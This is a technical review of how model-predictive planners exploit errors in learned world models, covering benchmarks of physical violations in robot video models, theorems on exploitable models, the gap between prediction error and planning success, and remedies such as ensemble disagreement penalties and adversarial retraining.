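In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained models on five simulated control tasks. A cart had to swing up a pole, a finger had to spin a hinged body, a cup had to catch a ball on a string, a two-legged walker had to walk, and a humanoid had to stand. The training data were recorded at five stages of another agent's training and ranged from random movements to near-perfect ones. They covered about one hour for the cart and five hours for the humanoid.

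The study varied one design choice at a time:

- whether the network predicted a single next state or a probability distribution
- how many steps ahead the training error covered
- how many separately trained networks made up the model (a group of such networks is an ensemble)
- how much noise went into the inputs during training

The planner was a version of CEM with replanning. Lutter and colleagues tuned its settings on the simulator and then kept them fixed, so that planning with the true dynamics served as a reference.

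On four tasks, planning with the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than planning with the true dynamics. On the humanoid task, every learned model failed, and the planner found actions that made the predicted humanoid float in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues also measured how often the planner overestimated its reward. It rarely did so with the true dynamics but often did with learned models, and on the humanoid task it did so at almost every time step.

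Among the other four tasks, the planner exploited model errors most in the finger and ball-in-cup tasks, where two moving bodies collide. The walker also makes contact, but with a fixed floor. When both bodies move, the point at which the dynamics change abruptly depends on the positions of both, so the same number of recordings probably covers it less well.

The ball hangs on a string below the cup, and the planner must swing it up over the rim. Because the reward depended on the distance to the goal, the planner instead tried the direct route through the bottom of the cup, and the model predicted that the ball would pass through. Yet the same model predicted collisions between ball and cup when it received recorded action sequences. Lutter and colleagues concluded that the main problem was not contact modelling but exploitation near abrupt changes in the dynamics. These explanations overlap,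 because a network that is accurate everywhere except in a thin zone around contact would do well on recorded collisions and still let the planner find a path through the cup. The planner, moreover, considered only 200 candidates in a single round each time it replanned.

Ensembles reduced the exploitation but did not stop it. Replacing one single-prediction network with several doubled the reward on the ball-in-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on the other tasks. Using more than five networks added little. The planner averaged the predicted reward over the networks, so if one network in five wrongly predicted that the ball would pass through the cup, the plan kept a fifth of the false gain. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the networks share, and these networks had learned from the same recordings.

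Prediction error was a poor guide to which model would work well for planning. On the ball task, the planner earned a high reward only when it used models with coarse time steps, although their error was ten times that of models with finer steps. Lutter and colleagues explained that the ball's path after a collision hardly matters here, as long as the model doesn't let the ball tunnel into the cup.

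### How often do current models break these rules?

For *MiraBench*, annotators graded 30 videos from each of four world models on 16 aspects of physical consistency. The two DreamDojo models take motor commands, while the other two take written instructions. The table gives the percentage of videos that received either of the two worst grades on a four-grade scale.

| Model | Interpenetration | Implausible cause of motion | Change of shape |
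|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | 70.0 | 13.8 | 86.7 |
| DreamDojo-14B | 69.0 | 20.7 | 66.7 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 55.2 | 20.0 | 56.7 |
| Happy Horse | 6.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |

The larger DreamDojo model distorted objects less often but let them overlap just as often. In a separate test, annotators graded 90 videos in which DreamDojo-14B predicted how a piece of fruit, a vegetable or a bottle would fall, and they gave none the top grade. The object did not accelerate properly in 60% of the videos, its path jumped in 47%, it disappeared in 19%, and it bounced implausibly in 16%.

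Yang, Ni and colleagues had annotators label 761 robot videos from five generators, each prompted with text and an image. Depending on the generator, objects moved without plausible contact in 20% to 81% of the videos. Objects appeared, vanished or multiplied in 13% to 56%, and passed through or into solid surfaces in 11% to 53%. The robot's links bent or stretched in 56% to 92%.

The rule that models break most often differs across these results. Interpenetration is far more common than implausible causes of motion in three of the four *MiraBench* models, but less common than contactless motion in all five generators in the study by Yang, Ni and colleagues. Input type doesn't explain the difference, because Wan2.1 also takes text but follows the *MiraBench* pattern. The scenes and definitions differ, though. *RoboProbe* counts objects that pass through or into a solid surface as interpenetration,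 and the *MiraBench* videos come from tasks chosen to test hidden objects.

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also found contact to be the weaker point. It scored 13 generators on six physical criteria and on instruction following. Every generator scored lowest on contact causality, which covers objects that rise while the gripper grasps empty space, and on support and motion, which covers objects that hover. Even the three best generators violated each of these two criteria in 14% to 17% of cases. A trained judge model assigned the scores. Its averages for the two criteria never differ by more than 0.007 and are identical for four generators, so it may barely distinguish them.

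Automatic measurements also add errors. The checks in *RoboProbe* raised false alarms on 8% to 18% of real recordings. They search for contact in image crops, because a gripper in front of an object can cover it in the image without touching it. *RoboPhys-3D* (2026) instead reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and compares it with a simulator, but the choice of reconstruction method alone changed its overall score by up to 21.8%. Where a recording of the same actions exists, the distance between the predicted and recorded paths can replace a judge. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026), for example, measures how far objects that should stay still drift in the prediction.

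### Ordinary and optimised actions

The models in these benchmarks received recorded commands, deliberately altered commands or written instructions, not actions chosen by a planner, so the rates measure errors that exist before any search begins. Checking predictions on held-out recordings against physical rules can find such errors, including the thinned screwdriver and, in another test by Ren and colleagues, cloth that sank below the floor while the grippers followed a recorded path. Lutter and colleagues' walker also sank slightly into the floor in ordinary rollouts.

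Planners do not always cause the violations that appear in their plans. The humanoid models also produced obviously wrong motion under ordinary actions, so the floating humanoid may not be a clear case of exploitation. In *Goal Force* (2026), a video model was given the force that a target object should experience and had to generate the events leading up to it. In most of its failures, the target began to move by itself, even though there was no search over actions.

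The ball in the cup is better evidence that optimisation can produce a violation, because the model predicted the collisions in ordinary sequences. The evidence is less complete for contactless motion. A model in *Modeling What Changes* (2026) predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 cm without contact in the unfamiliar states that a planner visited, and PointWorld predicted that objects would rise to their targets in plans that kept the gripper 3 to 12 cm away. Ren and colleagues trained separate models for prediction and planning, so their recorded and optimised actions tested different networks.

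A direct test would run the same model from the same starting states, once on recorded actions and once on the planner's chosen actions, and count the physical violations in each set. The difference between the two counts would be the number of violations added by the planner's search.

Such a count would still miss some exploitation, because a wrong prediction can satisfy every rule above. In *RoboPhys-3D*, models could score well on collision safety while placing objects and predicting their paths much less accurately. Suppose a model predicts that a loosely held carton stays in the gripper, but the real one slips out. The predicted motion is possible for some carton and some friction coefficient, so a program can reject it only with information about this carton's weight and how well the fingers grip it.

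## Would a more accurate model solve the problem?

A planner can't exploit a perfect model, because the predicted cost of every plan would be its true cost. Learned models always have some error, and the planner's resulting loss is at most $\epsilon(\hat a) - \epsilon(a^*)$, the error on the plan it chooses minus the error on the best plan. If better training halved the error on every candidate plan, it would also halve this bound.

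But training lowers the average error, which can fall while the worst errors stay the same. Suppose better training halves the ordinary errors in the carton example but leaves the rare false lifts. The mean squared error on recordings that contain no false lifts falls by 75%, yet a search is as likely as before to find a false lift and rank it first.

### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

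*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* approaches accuracy through rankings instead of the size of errors. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics. This is the expected sum of all future rewards, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts with weight $\gamma^k$ for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the value of the same policy under the learned model. The model is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

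$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The main theorem applies to sets of policies that assign probabilities to the actions in each state. The set must contain an open subset, meaning that it includes at least one policy along with every policy whose probabilities are slightly different. On such a set, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality, or all of them have the same value under the model or in reality. Restricting the robot to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one still contains an open subset.

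The proof compares slopes. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's values solve a system of linear equations, so $J$ and $\hat J$ are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities and have a gradient at every policy. Suppose that at some policy the two gradients have different directions. Then there is a change $v$ in the probabilities with

$$\nabla J \cdot v > 0 > \nabla \hat J \cdot v,$$

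and a small step along $v$ leads to a policy that is better in reality but worse in the model. Together with the starting policy, it forms a reversed pair. For example, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.99, 0.14)$ are only 8 degrees apart, but along $v = (0.07, -1)$ the first value rises at a rate of 0.07 and the second falls at the same rate.

The other possibility is that the two gradients have the same direction throughout the open subset. An equation between ratios of polynomials that holds on an open subset holds everywhere, so the directions then agree for all policies. $\hat J$ stays constant along any path where $J$ does, and any step that raises $J$ also raises $\hat J$. The two rankings are therefore identical, which is the case the theorem excludes.

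This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The theorem assumes that the two rankings differ somewhere and concludes that they can't differ only by ties, where the model gives equal values to two policies that are not equally good. It gives no minimum size for a reversal and no estimate of how often reversals occur. A reversed pair may also lie outside the region the planner searches. In the example with the two gradients, a planner that follows the model's gradient improves the true value at 99% of the fastest possible rate and never takes the step $v$.

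The theorem also doesn't apply to a CEM search, which compares a finite number of plans. If the true final heights of the candidates are at least 1 cm apart and the model is never wrong by more than 4 mm, it ranks them all correctly. The paper found no general guarantee for finite sets, but its counterexample is harmless. In that task, the three policies rank in the same order under all possible dynamics, so no model could lead the robot to choose the wrong one. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous states, such as the carton's position.

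### How far ahead can a planner safely look?

Small reversals are usually acceptable for a robot, so the paper adds a tolerance $\tau$ and counts only pairs of policies in which one is better by more than $\tau$ in reality and the other is better by more than $\tau$ in the model. Whether such pairs exist depends on the planning horizon and the model's accuracy.

The effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is the sum of all the discount weights. A discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ gives a horizon of 10 steps. The model's worst-case error, $\delta$, is the largest difference, over all states, actions and sets of next states, between the model's probability for the set and the true probability.

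The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a policy's value can change when the dynamics change. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original bound is so loose that it becomes useless at large discount factors, and they proved the tightest possible version. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is

$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}.$$

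The first term on the right is the value of a robot that earns the full reward at every step forever. The second is the value of a robot that earns the same reward but has a probability $\delta$ at each step of entering a state with no further reward. In the worst case, the model omits a small, constant risk of permanent failure. If a robot earns 1 for every step that it holds a carton and has a 1% chance per step of dropping it permanently, its value at an effective horizon of 11 is 10 instead of 11. At a horizon of 100, it is about 50 instead of 100.

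In a reversed pair that exceeds the tolerance, the model's errors on the two policies add up to more than $2\tau$, so at least one of them exceeds $\tau$. Setting the bound equal to $\tau$ and solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon,

$$h_{\text{safe}} = \frac{(1+\tau) + \sqrt{(1-\tau)^2 + 4\tau/\delta}}{2}.$$

No set of policies contains a reversal larger than $\tau$ at any effective horizon up to $h_{\text{safe}}$. For a tolerance of 1, the full reward of a single step, $h_{\text{safe}}$ simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A worst-case error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 allows about 33. Making the horizon ten times longer requires a worst-case error roughly a hundred times smaller.

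The paper proves with a small example that no horizon longer than $h_{\text{safe}}$ is safe in general. In terms of the carton, suppose that a firm grip never drops it and a loose grip drops it with probability $\delta$ at each step, but the model swaps the two. Every predicted probability is off by at most $\delta$, but a planner using the model chooses the loose grip. Once the effective horizon exceeds $h_{\text{safe}}$, the resulting loss exceeds the tolerance.

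The formula gives almost no assurance for deterministic models, which put all their probability on a single next state. If reality is also deterministic and the model gets even one transition wrong, $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to $1 + \tau$, or two steps for a tolerance of 1. Because $\delta$ depends on probabilities and not on distances, it is 1 whether the predicted carton is off by a metre or by one cell of a very fine grid. The bound on accumulated error does use distances, but it helps little at contact, where the dynamics change abruptly.

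Engineers can't measure $\delta$ in practice either, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, whereas validation error is an average over the recorded ones.

### Does lower prediction error lead to better plans?

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its usual name. Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded next states, while the planner maximises the reward. Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah. On recordings of expert runs, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but this trend broke down on data that covered more of the state space.

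They also deliberately searched for a bad model. They started from a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176. They then used an evolutionary search to adjust the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, so as to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood on validation data. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A model can therefore score well on validation data and still lead to bad planning. Ordinary training isn't designed to find such models, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise.

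Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, examined the same question on LeWorldModel, a 15-million-parameter world model that learns its own image features. Errors in learned features have no physical unit, so Cheung and He trained a decoder to read positions and angles from the features of real images, froze it, and applied it to the predicted features. They then trained the released model for five more epochs (passes through the data) with three random seeds. After each epoch, they measured the one-step error and the success of a CEM planner with replanning.

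On the block-pushing task PushT, the first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by another 11%, but success rose only to 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints saved after these five epochs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the original model changed the correlation to −0.88, but that figure depends almost entirely on the first epoch.

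The correlation of −0.010 is weaker evidence than it looks. If success had kept rising at the first epoch's rate per unit of error, the later epochs would have added about one percentage point, and Cheung and He estimate that their tests can't detect effects smaller than 4 to 7 points. On another task, the same unmodified model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84%, depending only on the random seed of the evaluation.

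Their result on TwoRoom, where an agent must pass through a doorway, is more convincing. The extra training removed 93% of the prediction error, but success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The original model had failed on 12% to 18% of the problems, so there was room for improvement.

One-step error may be the wrong measure, because planners use rollouts of many steps. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) therefore scaled the strength of models' predicted responses up or down and compared models with similar average error over five steps. Planning success still differed on most tasks. In three of them, a model with its responses scaled by 0.75 planned better than the unscaled model, at a similar error.

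In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) found an outright reversal with three versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom. The table gives the percentage of goals the planner reached. An error of 1 means that the model's predictions are no better than assuming that nothing moves.

| One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
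|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78 | 54 | 80 |
| 0.410 | 84 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.116 | 94 | 20 | 26 |

Success rose with accuracy for near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin for distant ones. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate models sent the agent past the goal so often that it finished farther away, on average, than an agent that moved at random. The table doesn't show that accuracy itself does harm, because Singh trained each version only once, used 50 problems per test, and also varied how the versions handled actions and images during training.

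*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this reversal to the planning objective rather than the predictions. If the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal doesn't reflect the route through the doorway, even perfect predictions can lead to a bad plan. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested this kind of limit on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks by replacing the learned model with the simulator, which makes no prediction errors. The paper concludes that a world model can guide planning only when the target lies close to the end of the predicted trajectory.

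A plan can fail without exploiting errors in the model. If the agent ends up exactly where the model predicted, but not at the goal, the plan's optimism is zero. More accurate predictions can't fix such a plan, and a success rate alone doesn't distinguish this failure from model exploitation.

### Which errors matter?

An error matters when it changes which plan the planner picks, either by making a bad plan look good, as in the false lift, or by making a good plan look bad. An error in the predicted colour of the table does neither if the cost function doesn't depend on colour.

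In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small test environment in which they could control which parts of the state a model predicted wrongly. An agent on an 8 by 8 grid has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions. Wang and colleagues took the true dynamics, added different amounts of noise to the two groups of numbers, and ran the same search with each of the 48 resulting models.

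Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only on the distractions reached the goal in 97% of runs, while the other, with most of its noise on the relevant numbers, reached it in 37%. Across all 48 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for error on the relevant numbers. When Wang and colleagues added seven trained networks to the comparison, the correlations were −0.25 and −0.84.

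Much of this follows from the design, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers. The effect of error size is more informative. Success stayed at 97% with position noise of up to 0.1 cells, then fell to 69% at 0.25 cells and 37% at 0.35. The planner rounds positions to whole cells, so small errors disappear. A gripper has a similar margin. If the open fingers leave 1 cm on each side of the carton, a 5 mm error does no harm, but a 1.5 cm error makes a finger hit the carton.

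The task also determines which errors matter. In a second task on the same grid, a colour value decided which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise on that value succeeded in 97% of runs on the first task but 82% on the second, where the agent walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 runs.

Neither error measure predicted planning success across the seven trained networks. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with higher error tended to plan slightly better. The table shows four of these networks, all trained on the same 20,000 transitions.

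| What the training emphasised | Total error | Error on relevant numbers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers equally | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Moments when the agent takes the key or opens the door | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| The relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Only the relevant numbers | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |

Both errors fall from the top row to the bottom, but the last two networks were by far the worst for planning. Wang and colleagues attribute the final row to the network's lack of training on the distractions, which meant its rollouts soon drifted out of the region it had learned. The second network's lead over the first is within the margin of error.

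Another network failed at one event, the agent picking up the key, which was rare in the 12,000 random moves it was trained on. When the agent picked up the key, the network predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key" instead of 1, and the door opens only above 0.5. The planner found no route to the goal, and the agent did not reach it in any run. Yet the network's average error on this number was 0.070, slightly less than the 0.080 of a network trained on balanced data. This error is the opposite of a false lift, because it made the only kind of plan that works look worse than it is.

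Choosing which errors to reduce takes knowledge that the data may not supply. When Wang and colleagues estimated from data which numbers matter, about 40% of the weight went to the distractions. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand, and models trained too close to that trajectory did worse because the system didn't stay on it. For a robot, mechanics provides some of the knowledge needed to choose. For example, whether a carton rises depends on the contact between fingers and cardboard, even though that contact takes up few pixels and few moments of a recording.

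### Do larger models and more data help?

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, provide the main evidence that accuracy does pay. They trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. All the models predict the features of the same frozen image encoder, so their errors are comparable. The measure was the average error over nine-step rollouts of recorded actions in scenes that the models had not seen. It fell with the training compute $C$, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, along the curve

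$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \beta \ln C}.$$

A curve fitted to the errors of the models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the two larger models, which were roughly 0.2, to within about 0.001.

Planning also improved. On a real robot arm, with one photograph as the goal, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped the object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it correctly in 27%. The rates for the 4-billion-parameter model were 60%, 30% and 21%. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper after a successful grasp and dropped the object.

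This is consistent with the flat results on PushT. These models differ in training compute by a factor of almost 5,000, whereas the errors of the 15 PushT checkpoints differ by about 15%. Large gains in accuracy can improve planning even if small differences are a poor guide to which of two similar models to use.

A larger model was not enough on tasks that required looking further ahead. When the arm had to reach around an obstacle, a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues had trained both on rollouts of only two steps. When they repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts and higher-resolution images, the reward rose steadily with compute. The new training also lowered $E$, the error that would remain with unlimited compute, so $E$ depends partly on the training method. Because they changed the rollout length and image resolution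 together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) replaces motor commands with learned codes and reports that larger models, longer training and more data all improved the predictions. For planning on real-robot recordings, longer training clearly helped, larger models helped mainly with one of two types of code, and more data made no significant difference. The paper suggests that its planning tasks may have been too easy to show the benefit, because they required only simple actions. Some physical errors, such as the overlapping bodies in DreamDojo's videos, also persist in larger models.

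A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the gap between prediction and execution has narrowed. A larger model may produce better plans because it ranks the good candidates more accurately, even if its rare false lifts are as frequent as before. Testing this would require comparing predicted and executed costs for the chosen plans at each model size, as Liu and colleagues did for a single model.

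The content of training data can matter more than the amount. In Wang and colleagues' grid world, a network trained on 4,000 transitions, some random and some from a near-expert agent, succeeded in 47% of runs. A network trained on 12,000 random transitions never succeeded, though it was also smaller. Without collecting new data, Cheung and He raised the share of rare block positions in training from 27% to 44%. Success on problems that started from those positions changed by +1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +6.0. Resampling can only repeat existing recordings, so if none of them shows fingers closing just beside a carton, it can't teach the model that the carton stays on the table.

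## Do uncertainty penalties and retraining stop the exploitation?

When the recordings have gaps, engineers can add a penalty that keeps the planner away from unreliable predictions. They can also retrain the model on what happens when the robot carries out the planner's choices. Neither remedy requires knowledge of mechanics.

### Penalising disagreement

A single network's prediction gives no indication of how much data supports it. Several networks trained from different initial weights do give one, because they tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and to differ where they are scarce. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, measure the disagreement of $N$ networks by the variance of their predictions around the average $\bar f$:

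$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\hat f_n(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2.$$

They add this up over the steps of a plan. In terms of costs, the planner then minimises

$$\hat C(a) + \alpha\sum_t u(\hat s_t, a_t),$$

where the weight $\alpha$ sets how much predicted performance the planner gives up to avoid disagreement.

Suppose five networks predict how high the carton will rise, and the cost is again the number of centimetres below 15. To simplify the arithmetic, $u$ here is the variance of the final heights only, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

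| Plan | Predicted heights (cm) | Average cost | Disagreement | Penalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | 10.8, 10.9, 11.0, 11.1, 11.2 | 4 | 0.025 | 4.0 |
| Missed grasp, one network correct | 15, 15, 15, 15, 0 | 3 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Missed grasp, no network correct | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one of the five networks correctly predicts that the carton stays on the table, the missed grasp still has the lower average cost, but the penalty reverses the planner's choice, as it would with any $\alpha$ above about 0.022. When all five networks make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the penalty is zero and no value of $\alpha$ helps.

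We can write the error of network $n$ as $b + \xi_n$, where $b$ is common to all the networks and $\xi_n$ is its own. The variance depends only on the $\xi_n$. If the networks' errors were independent, five networks would be strong protection. If each wrongly predicted a lift for one near miss in ten, all five would do so for only one in 100,000, and a search through 9,000 near misses would have about a 9% chance of finding one. But networks trained on the same recordings can all learn the same wrong rule, such as that a carton rises whenever fingers close nearby.

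The penalty can also make the planner reject good plans. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a plan that really lifts the carton to 15 cm scores below the 11 cm grasp if its disagreement exceeds 40 cm². An unusual but sound grip could cause that much disagreement.

PETS (Chua et al., 2018), an early planner of this type, uses an ensemble without a penalty. It samples rollouts from the different networks and ranks plans by their average result, so it would choose the missed grasp in the second row. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, added penalties for uncertain predictions. They were designed for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything in the real environment.

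### Penalising unfamiliar motion

An engineer can also penalise a plan for being unlike the recordings, whether or not several networks' predictions agree. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with a simulated chemical reactor. The planner controls two feed valves and one valve on an output stream, and must raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 300 kPa. The training recordings came from conventional controllers following random targets.

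A gradient planner using the learned model produced abrupt valve movements. When Boney and colleagues applied them to the reactor, the result differed greatly from the prediction and violated the pressure limit. The conventional controllers had probably made few such movements, so the recordings would have contained little information about their effects.

Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a network $g$ that learns to remove noise. They take short windows $x$ of recorded observations and actions, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and train $g$ to recover the originals. For the best possible denoiser,

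$$g(x) - x = \sigma^2\,\nabla_x \log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy recordings. The correction therefore points towards more familiar motion. The planner maximises the predicted return $G$ minus a penalty for the size of the corrections:

$$G - \alpha\sum_\tau \|g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\|^2.$$

Boney and colleagues recognised that a planner can exploit a penalty network just as it exploits a dynamics model. They argued that a denoiser avoids this because it models the slope of the log-density directly. That argument doesn't fully apply to the penalty above, which uses only the size of the slope. The slope is zero at the most familiar motion, but also at the least familiar point between two familiar ones. If half the recorded trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the denoiser's corrections toward the left and right cancel for a path through the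 middle. The penalty for that path is then zero, even though no recording contains it.

A successor method avoids this problem. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, train a network to output an energy $E$, a single number that is low for familiar transitions and high for unfamiliar ones. They corrupt a recorded transition $x$ into $y$ and minimise

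$$\left\|x - y + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial E(y)}{\partial y}\right\|^2,$$

so that moving against the energy's slope leads from the noisy transition back to the recorded one. The path through the middle now has a high energy even though the slope there is zero. This suits CEM, which needs a score for each plan and makes no use of slopes.

Both papers tested their penalties on a simulated cheetah with PETS models trained for 300 episodes. Gradient planning without a penalty failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With the denoising penalty, its average return was 12,796. CEM averaged 10,955 without a penalty, 12,967 with the denoising penalty and 13,052 with the energy penalty. The standard deviations were around 3,000, so these results don't show which penalty is better. The evidence that a penalty can make gradient planning work is stronger than the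 evidence that it improves CEM.

Neither penalty helped on three tasks with few motors. On one of them, balancing a pole on a cart, the planner stayed close to the recorded data even without a penalty. When the cheetah learned from scratch, the energy penalty gave good results after about 17 minutes of simulated experience, but PETS did better later in training. Boney, Kannala and Ilin attributed this to a lack of exploration. Penalizing unfamiliar motion helps the planner avoid the model's errors, but it also keeps the planner from collecting the data that would correct them.

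Penalising unfamiliar motion can help even when all the networks in an ensemble share an error, but only if the plan looks unusual. Most of the exploited plans that Tian and colleagues examined on Cube looked ordinary, so a penalty on single states or actions would miss most of them. The windows used by Boney and colleagues can also detect unusual combinations of states and actions, but only if the whole combination fits inside one window.

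### Do the penalties correct the right error?

Penalised methods score well on standard tests of offline learning. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) dispute that this is because they stop model exploitation. They replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. With no model errors to exploit, performance should have improved, but on most tasks it collapsed.

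The table shows normalised scores for MOBILE, a leading penalised method, and RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose. Both methods learned their policies from medium-quality recordings.

| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
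| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

The explanation lies in how these methods value the future. To limit accumulated error, they use rollouts of only $k$ steps, each starting from a recorded state. A second network, $Q(s,a)$, estimates all later rewards, and training moves it towards

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\pi$ the current policy. Some states can be reached in exactly $k$ steps but never sooner. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. They appear in the data as $s'$ but never as $s$, so training uses their values without ever correcting them.

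If an edge-of-reach state's value is overestimated at 1,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the step before it receives a value of at least 990 when rewards are non-negative, and the overestimate spreads backwards. The policy then learns to reach these states. In a small test with exact dynamics, Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. These made up 0.4% of the states sampled in training, and correcting their values solved the problem completely.

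The dynamics penalty had hidden this problem because the dynamics networks also tend to disagree far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states are common. With true dynamics there is no disagreement, so the penalty is zero. RAVL drops the dynamics penalty and instead trains several $Q$ networks and uses the lowest of their estimates, which keeps the value estimates pessimistic.

Sims and colleagues also checked whether false rewards from the learned model could explain the inflated values. That would have required rewards of around $10^8$ per step, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones.

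This is strong evidence about those benchmarks, whose learned models Sims and colleagues describe as highly accurate. It doesn't show that exploitation is rare elsewhere, and they suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty where model errors are large. The evidence also can't explain CEM's failures on Wall, because that planner scores the end of its rollout by the distance to the goal and uses no $Q$ network.

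Penalizing uncertainty in value estimates can also hurt performance. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) added such a penalty to two existing planners, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. The penalty is the product of a fixed weight, the mean of several value estimates, and their standard deviation. With it, TD-MPC2's average score on eight simulated humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166.

Nearly all of that fall came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. The average over the other seven tasks fell only from 150 to 133. BMPC's average over all eight tasks fell from 769 to 608, but without the reaching task it rose from 289 to 370.

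The formula may explain the difference. If all rewards double, both the mean and the standard deviation double, so the penalty quadruples. A weight that suits tasks with scores in the hundreds could therefore be far too large for a task with scores in the thousands.

### Retraining on the planner's own actions

Retraining can remove an error that all the networks share. The robot closes its fingers beside the carton, the carton stays on the table, and the recording enters the training data. The retrained model predicts a cost of 15 for the false lift instead of zero. The planner may then find another error, so the process has to continue for several rounds.

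Agrawal and colleagues tested this on DINO-WM with a method they call online world modelling. They take the start and end of a recorded trajectory and plan between them by gradient descent. They execute the planned actions in the simulator, add the real outcome to the data and train the model further. The idea comes from DAgger, which retrains a policy on the states its own actions lead to.

They compared this with adversarial world modelling, which needs neither a simulator nor new recordings. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes $\delta_z$ to the image features and $\delta_a$ to the action that make the model's prediction as bad as possible. It then trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite these changes:

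$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|\hat f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a) - z_{t+1}\big\|^2\right].$$

Finding the worst changes exactly would take a lot of computation, so Agrawal and colleagues start from random changes and take one step in the direction that increases the error, keeping every change within a fixed limit.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with replanning. The last column gives CEM with the original model for comparison. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to reach a target.

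| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Online retraining helped only on PointMaze. Even there, more plans succeeded but their optimism did not fall, whereas adversarial training reduced it.

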